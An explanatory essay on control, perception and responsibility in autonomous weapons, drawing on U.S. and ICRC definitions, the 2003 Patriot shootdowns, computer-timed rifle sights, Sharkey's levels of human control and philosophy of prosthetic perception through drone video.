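# Human and machine control and perception in autonomous weapons, and who is responsible for the killing

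## The two claims and the terms they need

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple ones, such as warship guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles, have existed for decades. States have argued about limits on these weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave themselves two years to work out an international instrument. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

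Much of this argument assumes that one can separate what a person did in an attack from what a machine did. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt this, and their doubts amount to two claims. The first, about control, is that people and machines share control of a strike and their shares are mixed. The second, about perception, is that someone's belief that a target is there comes partly from human eyes and partly from sensors and software. Either claim could be true without the other. A soldier might have full control of the trigger but see only what software shows her, or she might see the enemy with her own eyes but fire a missile she cannot call back.

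The best-known defenders of both claims are Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Jutta Weber, a philosopher of technology. Their paper *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) treats the way people describe the difference between humans and machines as "key" in any dispute over human and machine responsibility for killing. Anyone who wants to blame an operator, prosecute her or require her to stay in control has to know what she controlled and what she saw.

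### A farmer with a shovel

An invented case makes the claims easier to test. An operator watches thermal video from a small armed drone. A warm figure crosses a field with something long and thin in its hands. Software draws a box around the figure and labels it "armed". The operator looks, agrees, and marks the figure as the target. Then the radio link drops. The drone's guidance system keeps tracking the marked figure without her, and the drone completes the attack, killing a farmer who was carrying a shovel.

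The guidance worked, in that the drone hit what the operator had marked. She thought she was marking a gunman. The case does not specify how long she looked, whether she would have recognised a shovel without the label, whether anyone had told her how often the label was wrong, or whether she would have called the drone off if the link had held. Our opinion of her should depend on the answers.

Drones that can do the last part already exist. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that flies over an area and then dives on a target, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. People still did most of the piloting up to the final dive.

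### What counts as an autonomous weapon

By the two definitions that matter most in this debate, the drone that killed the farmer is not an autonomous weapon system at all.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version had "human operator" and that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" in 2023. The change seems to make little difference, since the new text defines an operator as a person.

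The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, as long as the operator controls the selection. The farmer's case fits this description almost step by step. The classification also affects which approvals a weapon needs. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, while a purely semi-autonomous weapon needs neither approval.

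The meaning of "select" therefore matters a great deal. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. In the farmer's case, the software identified an armed figure and the operator identified a target, seconds apart and from the same picture. She counts as having selected him because she made the mark. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its definition of target selection sets no minimum for how much thought an operator must give before marking a target.

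In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system by how it works, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. This definition covers technology as crude as a landmine, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines. The ICRC (2026) later wrote that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike.

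The two definitions cover many of the same weapons, but the American one depends on who selected the target, while the ICRC's wording emphasizes how little the user knows when she activates the weapon. Neither covers the farmer's case. The ICRC excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. The operator also knew exactly which figure the drone would hit, although she misidentified him.

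If the drone had attacked any figure that its software labelled "armed", without needing the operator to mark the target, it would have been an autonomous weapon system under both definitions. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, describes this arrangement as a "human-machine configuration" in which nobody evaluates the sensor data before the weapon applies force. In the farmer's case somebody did evaluate the data, but only after software had labelled it.

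These definitions may change. A UN expert group produced its own characterisation in September 2026, a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. Under that wording, a set of linked devices could be autonomous together even if none of them is autonomous alone. The American definitions given here date from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would protect American and allied forces if a revision reduced testing or the room for human judgement.

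A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve and does not itself fire. The ICRC deals with such systems separately from autonomous weapons. In the farmer's case, the labelling software functions as a decision-support system until the operator marks the target, and from then on the guidance software functions as a weapon. Both programs might run on the same small computer.

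### The targeting cycle and the loop

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Between finding and striking, a person or machine has to identify the target, track it and decide whether to attack. "Kill chain" is a common name for much the same sequence. Software helped find and identify the farmer, the operator decided to attack, and the guidance system tracked and struck him. With the link down, she could not assess the result on her screen, so somebody had to find the body to confirm it.

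A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the weapon attacks with nobody supervising it after activation. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" to its term "operator-supervised autonomous."

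The same machine can move between these categories, so the labels seem to describe moments in a weapon's use better than the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. In the farmer's case, the category changes within a single attack, because the operator is in the loop when she marks the figure and out of it once the link drops.

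Officials also use the terms loosely. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, complains that people often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the American military revised in April 2026. The new text contrasts current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This is a weaker assurance than human approval of each target, since it depends on which decisions count as critical. Many states and campaigners instead ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase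 that has its own problems.

### Perceiving through devices

A *sensorium* is everything that a person, a machine or a combination of the two uses to sense its surroundings. The operator's sensorium includes her eyes, the infrared detector on the drone, the software that turns heat readings into a picture, the labeled box, and the screen.

In medicine a prosthesis is an artificial replacement for a body part, but philosophers also use the word for things that people perceive through, such as a blind person's cane or a telescope. *Prosthetic perception* means perceiving through a device that extends, replaces or interprets what the senses give. The drone's camera extends the operator's sight to a distant field and shows her heat instead of visible light. The label "armed" interprets the picture for her, and she may have no way of checking how the software reached that conclusion.

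The academic field of science and technology studies examines how people make scientific knowledge and technical devices, and how these in turn change the people who use them. Its researchers often spend long periods watching people at work in laboratories and control rooms. They tend to doubt that technology develops along a fixed path. Suchman and Weber accordingly treat the growing automation of weapons as the effect of practices in which people can intervene, and they openly aim to strengthen the case against this automation. A reader could accept either their account of how people and machines work together or their opposition to automating weapons without accepting the other.

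Perception matters here because of the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that attackers may target only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Suchman and Weber start from the premise that the legality of killing in war depends on being able to tell combatants from non-combatants. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use today's autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature, and mostly in places without civilians. A figure in a field is much harder to classify. Even a correct label of "armed" would not have settled whether the person was a combatant, because some farmers own rifles.

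### Cause, blame and liability

"Who is responsible for the farmer's death?" can be a question about causes, about blame or about law.

Anything that helped bring about the death is *causally* responsible for it. This includes the label, the mark, the guidance system and the officer who sent the drone up. It also includes the lost link, if the operator would otherwise have noticed the shovel and called off the attack.

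*Moral* responsibility is narrower, since a person has it only if it would be fair to blame her. Philosophers usually require that she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it, or was at fault for not knowing. The two claims about autonomous weapons bear on these conditions. If control is mixed, the operator may not have had enough of it, and if perception is mixed, her ignorance may not be her fault.

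*Legal* responsibility depends on the rules of a particular body of law. Criminal law generally asks what the accused intended or knew. A state may owe reparation for an unlawful strike even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. The ICRC insists that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions about the use of force.

These are easy to confuse. The labelling software is plainly one of the causes of the death, but few people would blame it or put it on trial. The operator is also one of the causes, and whether she deserves blame remains an open question.

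### Four meanings of "blurring"

When people write that autonomous weapons blur the line between human and machine, they can mean at least four things.

They may only mean that people and machines divide the tasks. The software detects, the operator marks and the guidance system steers. This is true of the farmer's case and of many ordinary weapons, and one could write down who or what did each step.

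They may mean that nobody can tell the contributions apart afterwards. Suppose the operator does not know whether she would have seen a rifle without the label, and nobody kept the video. There may still be a fact about what the label contributed to her mistake, but no one can recover it. Better record-keeping would preserve the video, but it might not help with her memory.

Or they may mean that the machine shapes what the person sees and decides. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of operators the same thermal video, with the label visible to only one group, and counting how many in each group mark the farmer. A large difference would show that the label influences people, but not that the decision stopped being theirs, just as a judge misled by a witness is still the one who decided the verdict.

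The most radical meaning is that no line between human and machine exists until people, devices and procedures are arranged in a way that draws one. On this view, no part of the seeing or deciding belonged to the operator by nature. The selection became hers because the screen's designers required her to make a mark, and that mark counted as selection under the directive. Suchman and Weber's theory of distributed agency is a version of this view.

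Evidence that people and machines divide the tasks does not by itself support the radical view. When one clerk counts the money and another signs the receipt, they share the work, but it is clear who did what. The first meaning can therefore be true of a strike while the fourth is false. The ICRC's position is close to this combination. It accepts that machine processes can carry out certain technical tasks in an attack, but holds that humans always make the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

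A defender of the radical view could reply that somebody had to set up the clerks' jobs, and the weapons definitions give this reply some support. Under Directive 3000.09, a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that its seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. If they fired the same missile with less care, it could end up choosing among whatever the seeker finds. The procedures therefore help determine which category the weapon falls into. That does not establish that a particular strike contains no facts about who did what until someone classifies it. The software labelled the farmer before the operator marked him, and that order does not depend on what the Pentagon calls either step.

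## Shared control over a single shot

Dividing control into five powers helps show who or what did each step of an attack. A different person or device can hold each power.

- *Choosing the target* is settling which person or object the weapon will attack.
- *Starting the attack* is taking the step without which the weapon would not fire at all.
- *Timing the shot* is settling the exact moment at which it fires.
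- *Steering the weapon* is guiding the missile, bullet or drone on its way.
- *Stopping the attack* is calling it off, before or after the weapon fires.

Software suggested the target, but the operator who killed the farmer chose it and started the attack. She could have called the drone off until the radio link dropped. After that, the guidance system kept steering, but no person or machine could stop the attack.

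Holding a power here means only that a person's action determines the outcome. A person can determine it by accident or because of false information, and American missile crews did both in Iraq in 2003.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his help to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow then designed an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to calculate where gunners should aim. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, the historian Peter Galison explains in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). A gunner who aimed at the plane's current position would miss, and one who assumed it would fly straight would miss if the pilot swerved.

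The predictor tracked one plane by radar and extrapolated from a statistical pattern in its movements over the last several tens of seconds. It started afresh with each plane because Wiener found that data from one pilot did not reliably predict how another would fly. It never predicted successfully more than a couple of seconds ahead, and it remained a prototype. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success", but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as feedback, in which a system keeps acting to reduce the difference between its present state and an intended one.

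Wiener treated the pilot and the plane as a single machine. If a plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, he did not care whether the cause was an unstable design, a clumsy pilot or the wind. He analysed his own side's gunner in the same way. The gunner took a moment to act on his decision to turn the gun, and the gun took another to move, but Wiener wanted only the total delay. He modelled both men as servomechanisms, devices that correct their own motion by feedback, as a self-guided torpedo does. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994), an earlier article with the same title as the interview, traces how Wiener came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind and then of the Allied gunner's.

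In the interview, Galison says that the pilot was "so merged with machinery that his human/nonhuman status was blurred", but adds that this was from the radar operator's point of view. The qualification matters because Wiener left out the difference between pilot and plane only because he could predict the flight path without it. An insurer can likewise treat a driver and her car as one risk while still distinguishing between them. The predictor shows that people can usefully describe a human and a machine as one system, but not that their contributions are impossible to tell apart.

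If the predictor had worked, the gun crew would presumably have picked the plane and opened fire. The predictor's calculation and the gunner's reflexes would together have determined when and in what direction the shell left the barrel. After that, nobody could have steered it or called it back.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

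During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. These were two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, a rate that a report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

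The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to very broad criteria, which the army had based on many such missiles around the world instead of on the known Iraqi threat. The system also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and launched.

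On this account, people started the attack and decided when it happened. The timing mattered because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if they had waited for its flight path to change. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, but it uses the word in an older military sense, to describe the crew's isolation. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

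It is less clear how much of a decision the crew made in launching. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the army's habit of relying on automatic mode, while the British summary attributes the launch to the crew without naming a mode.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director had forgotten, or never known, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

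So the director started the attack without meaning to. Commanders had introduced the standby setting to restrain firing, but with the system in automatic mode, taking it off standby made it fire.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and according to Hawley it found an American F/A-18 instead. No person had picked out that aircraft, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged it. Operators could in principle have aborted the interceptor in flight. An army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, but Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted.

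### Rifles that wait

With an ordinary rifle, pulling the trigger both starts the attack and times the shot. Some computerised sights separate the two. In the SMASH sights made by the company Smart Shooter, software finds possible targets in view and draws a box around one, and the shooter uses a switch to select it and lock on (Wasserbly, 2023). The shooter then keeps the crosshairs on the target and pulls the trigger, but the rifle fires only when the computer calculates that the bullet will hit, allowing for the target's movement. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020) describes a version with a special pistol grip that blocks the shot until the aim is good.

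One can describe the arrangement as a person firing while a device holds back bad shots, or as a device firing with a person's permission. The maker, Smart Shooter, uses terms that fit both descriptions. Its data sheet *SMASH 3000* (2024) lists a "Fire Block Mechanism" among the components, and its *SMASH 3000* (2026) lists a "Fire Timing Mechanism". On its website, Smart Shooter recommends the sight for shooting at someone hiding behind a hostage, and says the computer "makes the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire".

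The delay between the trigger pull and the shot matters ethically because the target might raise his hands in that time, or the hostage might move. The computer is checking the aim, so it would be up to the shooter to notice. According to American Security Today, the rifle fires only while the shooter is holding down the trigger, so a shooter who reacts in time can cancel the shot by letting go.

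An ordinary rifle fires as soon as the shooter pulls the trigger, leaving no chance to stop the shot. The computerised sight takes control of the timing away from the shooter but gives them a brief chance to stop. It may also make the bullet more likely to hit only the person the shooter chose, so giving a machine control over one part of the shot can leave a person with more control over the result.

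The phrase "a human pulls the trigger" conveys little about the human's role in aiming. AIMLOCK, a different American device, holds the weapon in a frame with motors that point the barrel at the target and correct for the shooter's unsteadiness. The U.S. Army's *Automatic targeting system sets sights on improving hit probability* stresses that a human must still pull the trigger, but says in the same sentence that AIMLOCK "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop". AIMLOCK does the aiming, whereas SMASH leaves it to the soldier and delays the shot until the aim is good enough.

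### Drones that lose their operator

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, and a drone that needs its operator throughout the flight is useless once the link fails. Some drones there, including the one that killed the farmer, can therefore continue without the link.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks. Autonomy is especially valuable where communications fail, but the paper argues that the technical weaknesses of current AI models are also most dangerous there. Although the group is promoting a law, its point about communications holds for any drone of this kind, because the designers added the software for situations in which the operator can no longer stop the attack.

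How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies alone and what the operator could have learned in that time. If the link fails a second before impact, she could have learned almost nothing more. If it fails a minute before, the man she took for a gunman may put down his shovel and pick up a child, and she won't see it. Hit rates don't measure this kind of error, because a drone that always struck its marked target would have a perfect record even if it killed a farmer marked by mistake.

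The table sets out who or what held each power. It gives the two Patriot cases separately because they differ on nearly every row.

| Power | Predictor, as planned | Patriot and the Tornado | Patriot and the F/A-18 | Computer-timed rifle | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Gun crew | Crew, relying on the computer's classification | No person; the interceptor's seeker found the jet | Shooter, with suggestions from the sight | Operator |
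| Starting the attack | Gun crew | Crew, by the British account | Tactical director, by mistake | Shooter | Operator |
| Timing the shot | Predictor and gunner together | Crew, within about a minute | Automatic mode, once a launcher was ready | Computer, while the shooter holds the trigger | Guidance software, in the final dive |
| Steering the weapon | Nobody, once the shell has left | Missile guidance | The interceptor's seeker, at the end | Nobody, once the bullet has left | Operator, then guidance software |
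| Stopping the attack | Crew, until the gun fires | Crew, even in flight | Operators, if they realised that an attack had begun | Shooter, until the rifle fires | Operator, until the link fails |

### Sharkey's five levels

Many people prefer to measure human control on a single scale. The best-known scale for weapons comes from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns on these weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

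1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects a target and starts the attack without any person's involvement.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal and thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the person really deliberates. He rejects the rest. He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led one to question it. He thinks the shortage of time at level 4 makes this bias worse, and that attacking unless someone objects reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians.

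Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt a slightly modified version and order its levels by decreasing human control and increasing machine control. They propose that the level the law requires for each use should depend on the mission, the place and the weapon's tasks. This is more flexible than one rule for all weapons, but they still assume that human control falls as machine control rises.

The rifle sight does not fit that assumption. Its user picks a person and pulls the trigger, which puts the rifle at level 1, or perhaps level 2 if the sight suggested the target. But the computer controls when the rifle fires, and none of the five levels covers timing. Moving the rifle to levels 3 to 5 to reflect the computer's role would be a mistake, because software selects the target at those levels. In another wording of the scale, from ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity*, a person at the top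 level both selects the target and initiates any attack, two powers that the rifle sight separates.

Sharkey could fairly answer that he designed the scale to protect deliberation about who may lawfully be a target, which a fraction of a second in the timing seldom affects. He would be right about most rifle shots, but the drone does not fit his scale as well. His account of level 1 also requires a means of quickly suspending the attack, so level 1 excludes the drone's operator, who has no such means once the link drops. Level 2 roughly describes how she chose the farmer, since software had suggested him. But it would describe her choice equally well if the link had held, so it does not capture her loss of the power to suspend the attack.

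The Patriot cases are also hard to assign to a level. Sharkey, who dates them to 2004, cites them as an example of errors caused by having to veto quickly, which is level 4. If the British account is right, the crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch, which is level 3, although they were certainly in a hurry. The F/A-18 case was formally at level 4 because the system was in automatic mode, but the tactical director did not know that there was anything to veto. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By that standard, the same switch setting could amount to level 4 with an adequately trained crew and level 5 without one.

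Sharkey concludes with five separate conditions for meaningful control, including enough time to deliberate and a way to abort. A weapon can meet one condition and fail another, so the list allows for mixed cases, which his scale of levels does not.

### The arrow

A sceptic may find this division of labour unremarkable, because archery has divided the work in a similar way for thousands of years without blurring the line between human and weapon. An archer chooses a target and decides when to release the arrow. She cannot steer it or call it back after that, but nobody thinks the arrow shares control of the shot.

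This objection is good, and it rules out several supposed cases of blurring. The predictor's shell would have been like an arrow with better aim, and a SMASH bullet is also like an arrow once it has left the barrel. The loss of the power to stop the weapon, which looked so troubling in the drone, is common to almost everything people have ever thrown or shot at each other.

The reply depends on what the weapon does after release. Suppose someone rearranged the people and objects in front of it while it was in flight. The arrow would follow the same path and hit whatever now stood there. A drone locked on to the farmer would change course to follow him. A third weapon might switch from the farmer to someone else whose sensor reading matched better. This third weapon chooses again among objects after release, which the archer's arrow never does.

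Huelss's *Norms are what machines make of them* quotes the roboticist Winfield, who makes a related distinction between automated systems, which run through a fixed sequence of actions, and autonomous systems, whose actions depend on what their sensors detect. This definition of autonomy is slightly too broad for the present question. The drone that follows the farmer responds to its sensors throughout its descent, but it is still carrying out the operator's choice of target. The target stops being her choice only if the drone can switch to another object.

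The F/A-18 shootdown was a real case of such a switch. The tactical director was responding to a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a plane that no one had selected. A drone built only to track could also switch targets by accident. If the farmer walked behind a tractor and his neighbour came out on the other side, the software might track the neighbour instead. Whether a weapon switches targets can therefore depend on the scene as well as on the weapon's design.

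None of this requires the weapon to have intentions. Wiener thought it made perfect sense to say that a guided torpedo was "trying" to hit a boat, because he defined purpose as nothing more than self-correcting motion towards a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition would count almost anything as purposeful, including a brick that falls on a passer-by. Wiener answered that guided missiles are active in a way that a weighted roulette wheel is not. The test with the rearranged objects works whoever is right, because it depends only on what the weapon would have hit, which an engineer could work out without any theory of purpose.

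The sceptic's second example is a hunter who sends a dog into a wood. The dog chooses the rabbit, but everyone still holds the hunter answerable for what it kills. That seems correct. The user of a weapon that selects its own targets likewise doesn't choose the particular target, but she may still be to blame for releasing the weapon where it could select badly.

The F/A-18 case also gives less support than one might expect to the radical view that there is no line between human and machine until some arrangement creates one. Hawley can trace the sequence from the false track to the order, the launch and the seeker, and say at each point whether a person or a device was responsible for what happened next. These contributions are clear even though no human had chosen to attack the plane whose pilot was killed.

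## Prosthetic perception: seeing through sensors and software

The operator who killed the farmer chose her target from a thermal image already labeled "armed". The camera and software had largely determined her options. Did she see a gunman, or see a shape and read that it was a gunman? Philosophers have worked on this kind of question for decades, mostly using less violent examples.

### The cane and the thermometer

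The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) thought people perceive with their whole bodies. He rejected the idea of the body as a mere object that a mind commands, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* explains. In his example of a blind man's cane, the body seems to reach beyond the skin. A beginner feels the handle press against his palm and has to work out where the kerb is. After enough practice, he stops attending to the handle and feels the kerb at the tip, perceiving with the cane much as he does with his fingers.

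Some philosophers object that the example of the blind man's cane is a sighted man's idea of blindness and ignores the social side of being blind. Strangers who see the cane may treat its owner differently. Drones also affect the people who see them, and people on the ground can be very aware of a machine that its crew has stopped noticing.

Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, contrasted devices that people perceive through, such as glasses, with devices that they read, such as thermometers. He wrote the two relations as formulas:

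(person – device) → world

person → (device – world)

The arrow shows the direction of the person's attention. Glasses are on the person's side of the arrow because the wearer looks through them at the world. A thermometer is on the world's side. Someone indoors can read on it that the street is freezing without feeling cold.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, in *Cyborg intentionality*, replaced the dash in the thermometer formula with another arrow:

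person → (device → world)

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean directedness, the fact that seeing is always seeing something, which has little to do with intending. Verbeek argues that devices have a directedness of their own, which an engineer might call sensitivity. A thermometer responds only to temperature, and a sound recorder picks up background noise that a person in conversation ignores. Someone using such a device attends to its output, and Verbeek calls this combination of human and device directedness "composite intentionality". He uses "hybrid intentionality" only for devices that merge with the body, such as an implanted chip.

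One of his examples is a photographer who works by starlight and leaves the shutter open for hours. Anything that briefly moves through the scene leaves no trace, so the photograph would show the farmer's field but not the farmer.

Some devices fit these categories badly. *Embodying a translation technology* argues that the cochlear implant is one of them. The implant converts sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. A practised wearer hears voices through it, although the signals look like a code for her to read. Whether someone perceives through a device or reads it may therefore depend on her training as well as on the device.

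### Three tests

These ideas suggest three tests for anything a soldier perceives through.

*Noticing* refers to whether the user is aware of the device while using it. A user who has stopped noticing the device can work with it quickly and comfortably, but she is unlikely to think to doubt it.

*Checking* concerns whether the user can compare the device's output with another source. Someone who distrusts an outdoor thermometer can open the door and feel the air. The other source must be independent, because a second thermometer with the same manufacturing fault would repeat the first one's error.

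*Scene or verdict* describes what the device gives the user. A window gives a scene, which people can search for things its builders did not have in mind. A smoke alarm gives a verdict, an answer to one question without the evidence for it. Many devices are in between.

A device can do well on one test and badly on another. Everyone notices a smoke alarm, and it is easy to check by looking for a fire, but it gives only a verdict. The tests indicate whether the user could discover the device's mistakes. They don't measure accuracy, and a good alarm will detect some fires sooner than a person at the window.

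### Binoculars and drone video

Binoculars are an easy case because a practised user hardly notices them, can lower them or walk closer to check, and sees a scene. Even so, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put the miss rate for soldiers using aids such as binoculars, cameras and portable radars at 47 percent or more in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012).

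Drone video also shows a scene, but a poorer one. Derek Gregory's *From a View to a Kill* (2011) describes the feeds from the Predator and the Reaper, the drones the United States flew in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Predator's camera sent 30 frames a second, but observers complained that zooming in was like looking through a soda straw. The U.S. Air Force planned to widen the view with Gorgon Stare, five cameras that would each take two frames a second at lower resolution. At that rate, a walking man covers about 70 centimetres between frames. A wider view would have shown more of the farmer's surroundings, perhaps including other people at work, but lost some of the detail and movement that distinguish digging from carrying a rifle.

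The picture also arrives late. Crews in Nevada flew drones over Afghanistan by satellite. A signal travels more than 70,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light, and the equipment at each end adds to the delay. This hardly matters when the crew is watching a parked truck, but it matters more in the last moments before impact, because people below can move while the missile is in flight. Gregory quotes a Predator pilot who saw two boys on a bicycle ride into the frame seconds before his missile struck.

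Drone crews cannot walk closer for a better look, but other people can check their reading of the video. Gregory put the number of people needed to support one patrol at 185, of whom 34 analysed video, and commanders and military lawyers could watch as well. Most of these people were watching the same feed, so an analyst in Virginia could correct a pilot who misread the picture but could not correct for a camera that made a shovel look like a rifle. Only American troops on the ground, who could receive the video on laptops, might have compared it with what they saw themselves, if they were near enough.

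How much crew members notice the equipment seems to depend on their job. In *The prosthetics of military violence*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, Gregory discusses Timothy Cullen's study of Air Force crews learning to fly the Reaper. After a couple of hundred hours, the sensor operators, who point the camera, began to feel like part of the machine. They shifted in their seats to look around objects on the screen and tilted their heads as the aircraft approached a target. Their instructors thought that operators who felt this way could concentrate longer on a scene. The pilots, who sat in the same control station, had this feeling less than the sensor operators did, and less than they had in their previous aircraft.

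The cultural theorist Joseph Pugliese did most to apply the idea of prosthetics to drones. *Prosthetics of law and the anomic violence of drones* (Pugliese, 2011) contrasts two ways of relating law to the technology. In the "parenthetical" view, law authorises the killing and at the same time suspends the link between the drone's operator and the resulting death. In the "prosthetic" view, people and technology are inseparable, and the pilot becomes "coextensive with the drone" through a series of instruments. Cullen's findings support the prosthetic view as a description of how some sensor operators feel, but support it less well for pilots, who were Pugliese's example.

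Feeling that a camera is part of your body is different from being responsible for what it shows. A sensor operator who leans to look around a wall won't see any more of what is behind it, because leaning doesn't move the camera.

Pugliese points out that his prosthetic metaphor also has a grim literal side, because drones leave civilians needing artificial limbs. Gregory adds the scholar Sarah Jain's remark that the body a prosthesis extends is usually not the one it wounds.

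### Sound on one side, sight on the other

Drone pilots can hear ground commands, but the video they watch is silent because the drone carries no microphone. The legal scholar Nasser Hussain makes this silence the central subject of *The Sound of Terror*, an essay in Boston Review. He thinks it makes the people on the screen seem lifeless even before the missile hits them. He adds that the camera always films from above, so nobody in the picture can look back.

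People under a drone, by contrast, can hear it but mostly cannot see it at 30,000 feet. In the tribal areas of Pakistan, people called drones *machar*, mosquitoes. They could hear the buzz for hours without knowing whom the drone was following or whether it would fire. David Rohde, a journalist whom the Taliban held captive for seven months, called the sound "a constant reminder of imminent death". Parents kept children home from school, and tribal councils hesitated to meet. Hussain worries that arguments about a strike's precision are limited to what the camera shows and leave out this harm.

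Hussain blames the silence for part of the crews' detachment. Gregory thinks detachment is the wrong worry. He reports that crews working from Nevada constantly said they were eighteen inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen, rather than thousands of miles away. It struck him that they felt close to the troops on their own side. A commander described hearing gunfire and a soldier calling for help over the radio. A Predator pilot wrote that he "knew people down there", meaning the American soldiers and marines whose faces he had learned to recognise. Gregory argues that this closeness can make crews quicker to see the other side as a threat. His main example is a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed civilians.

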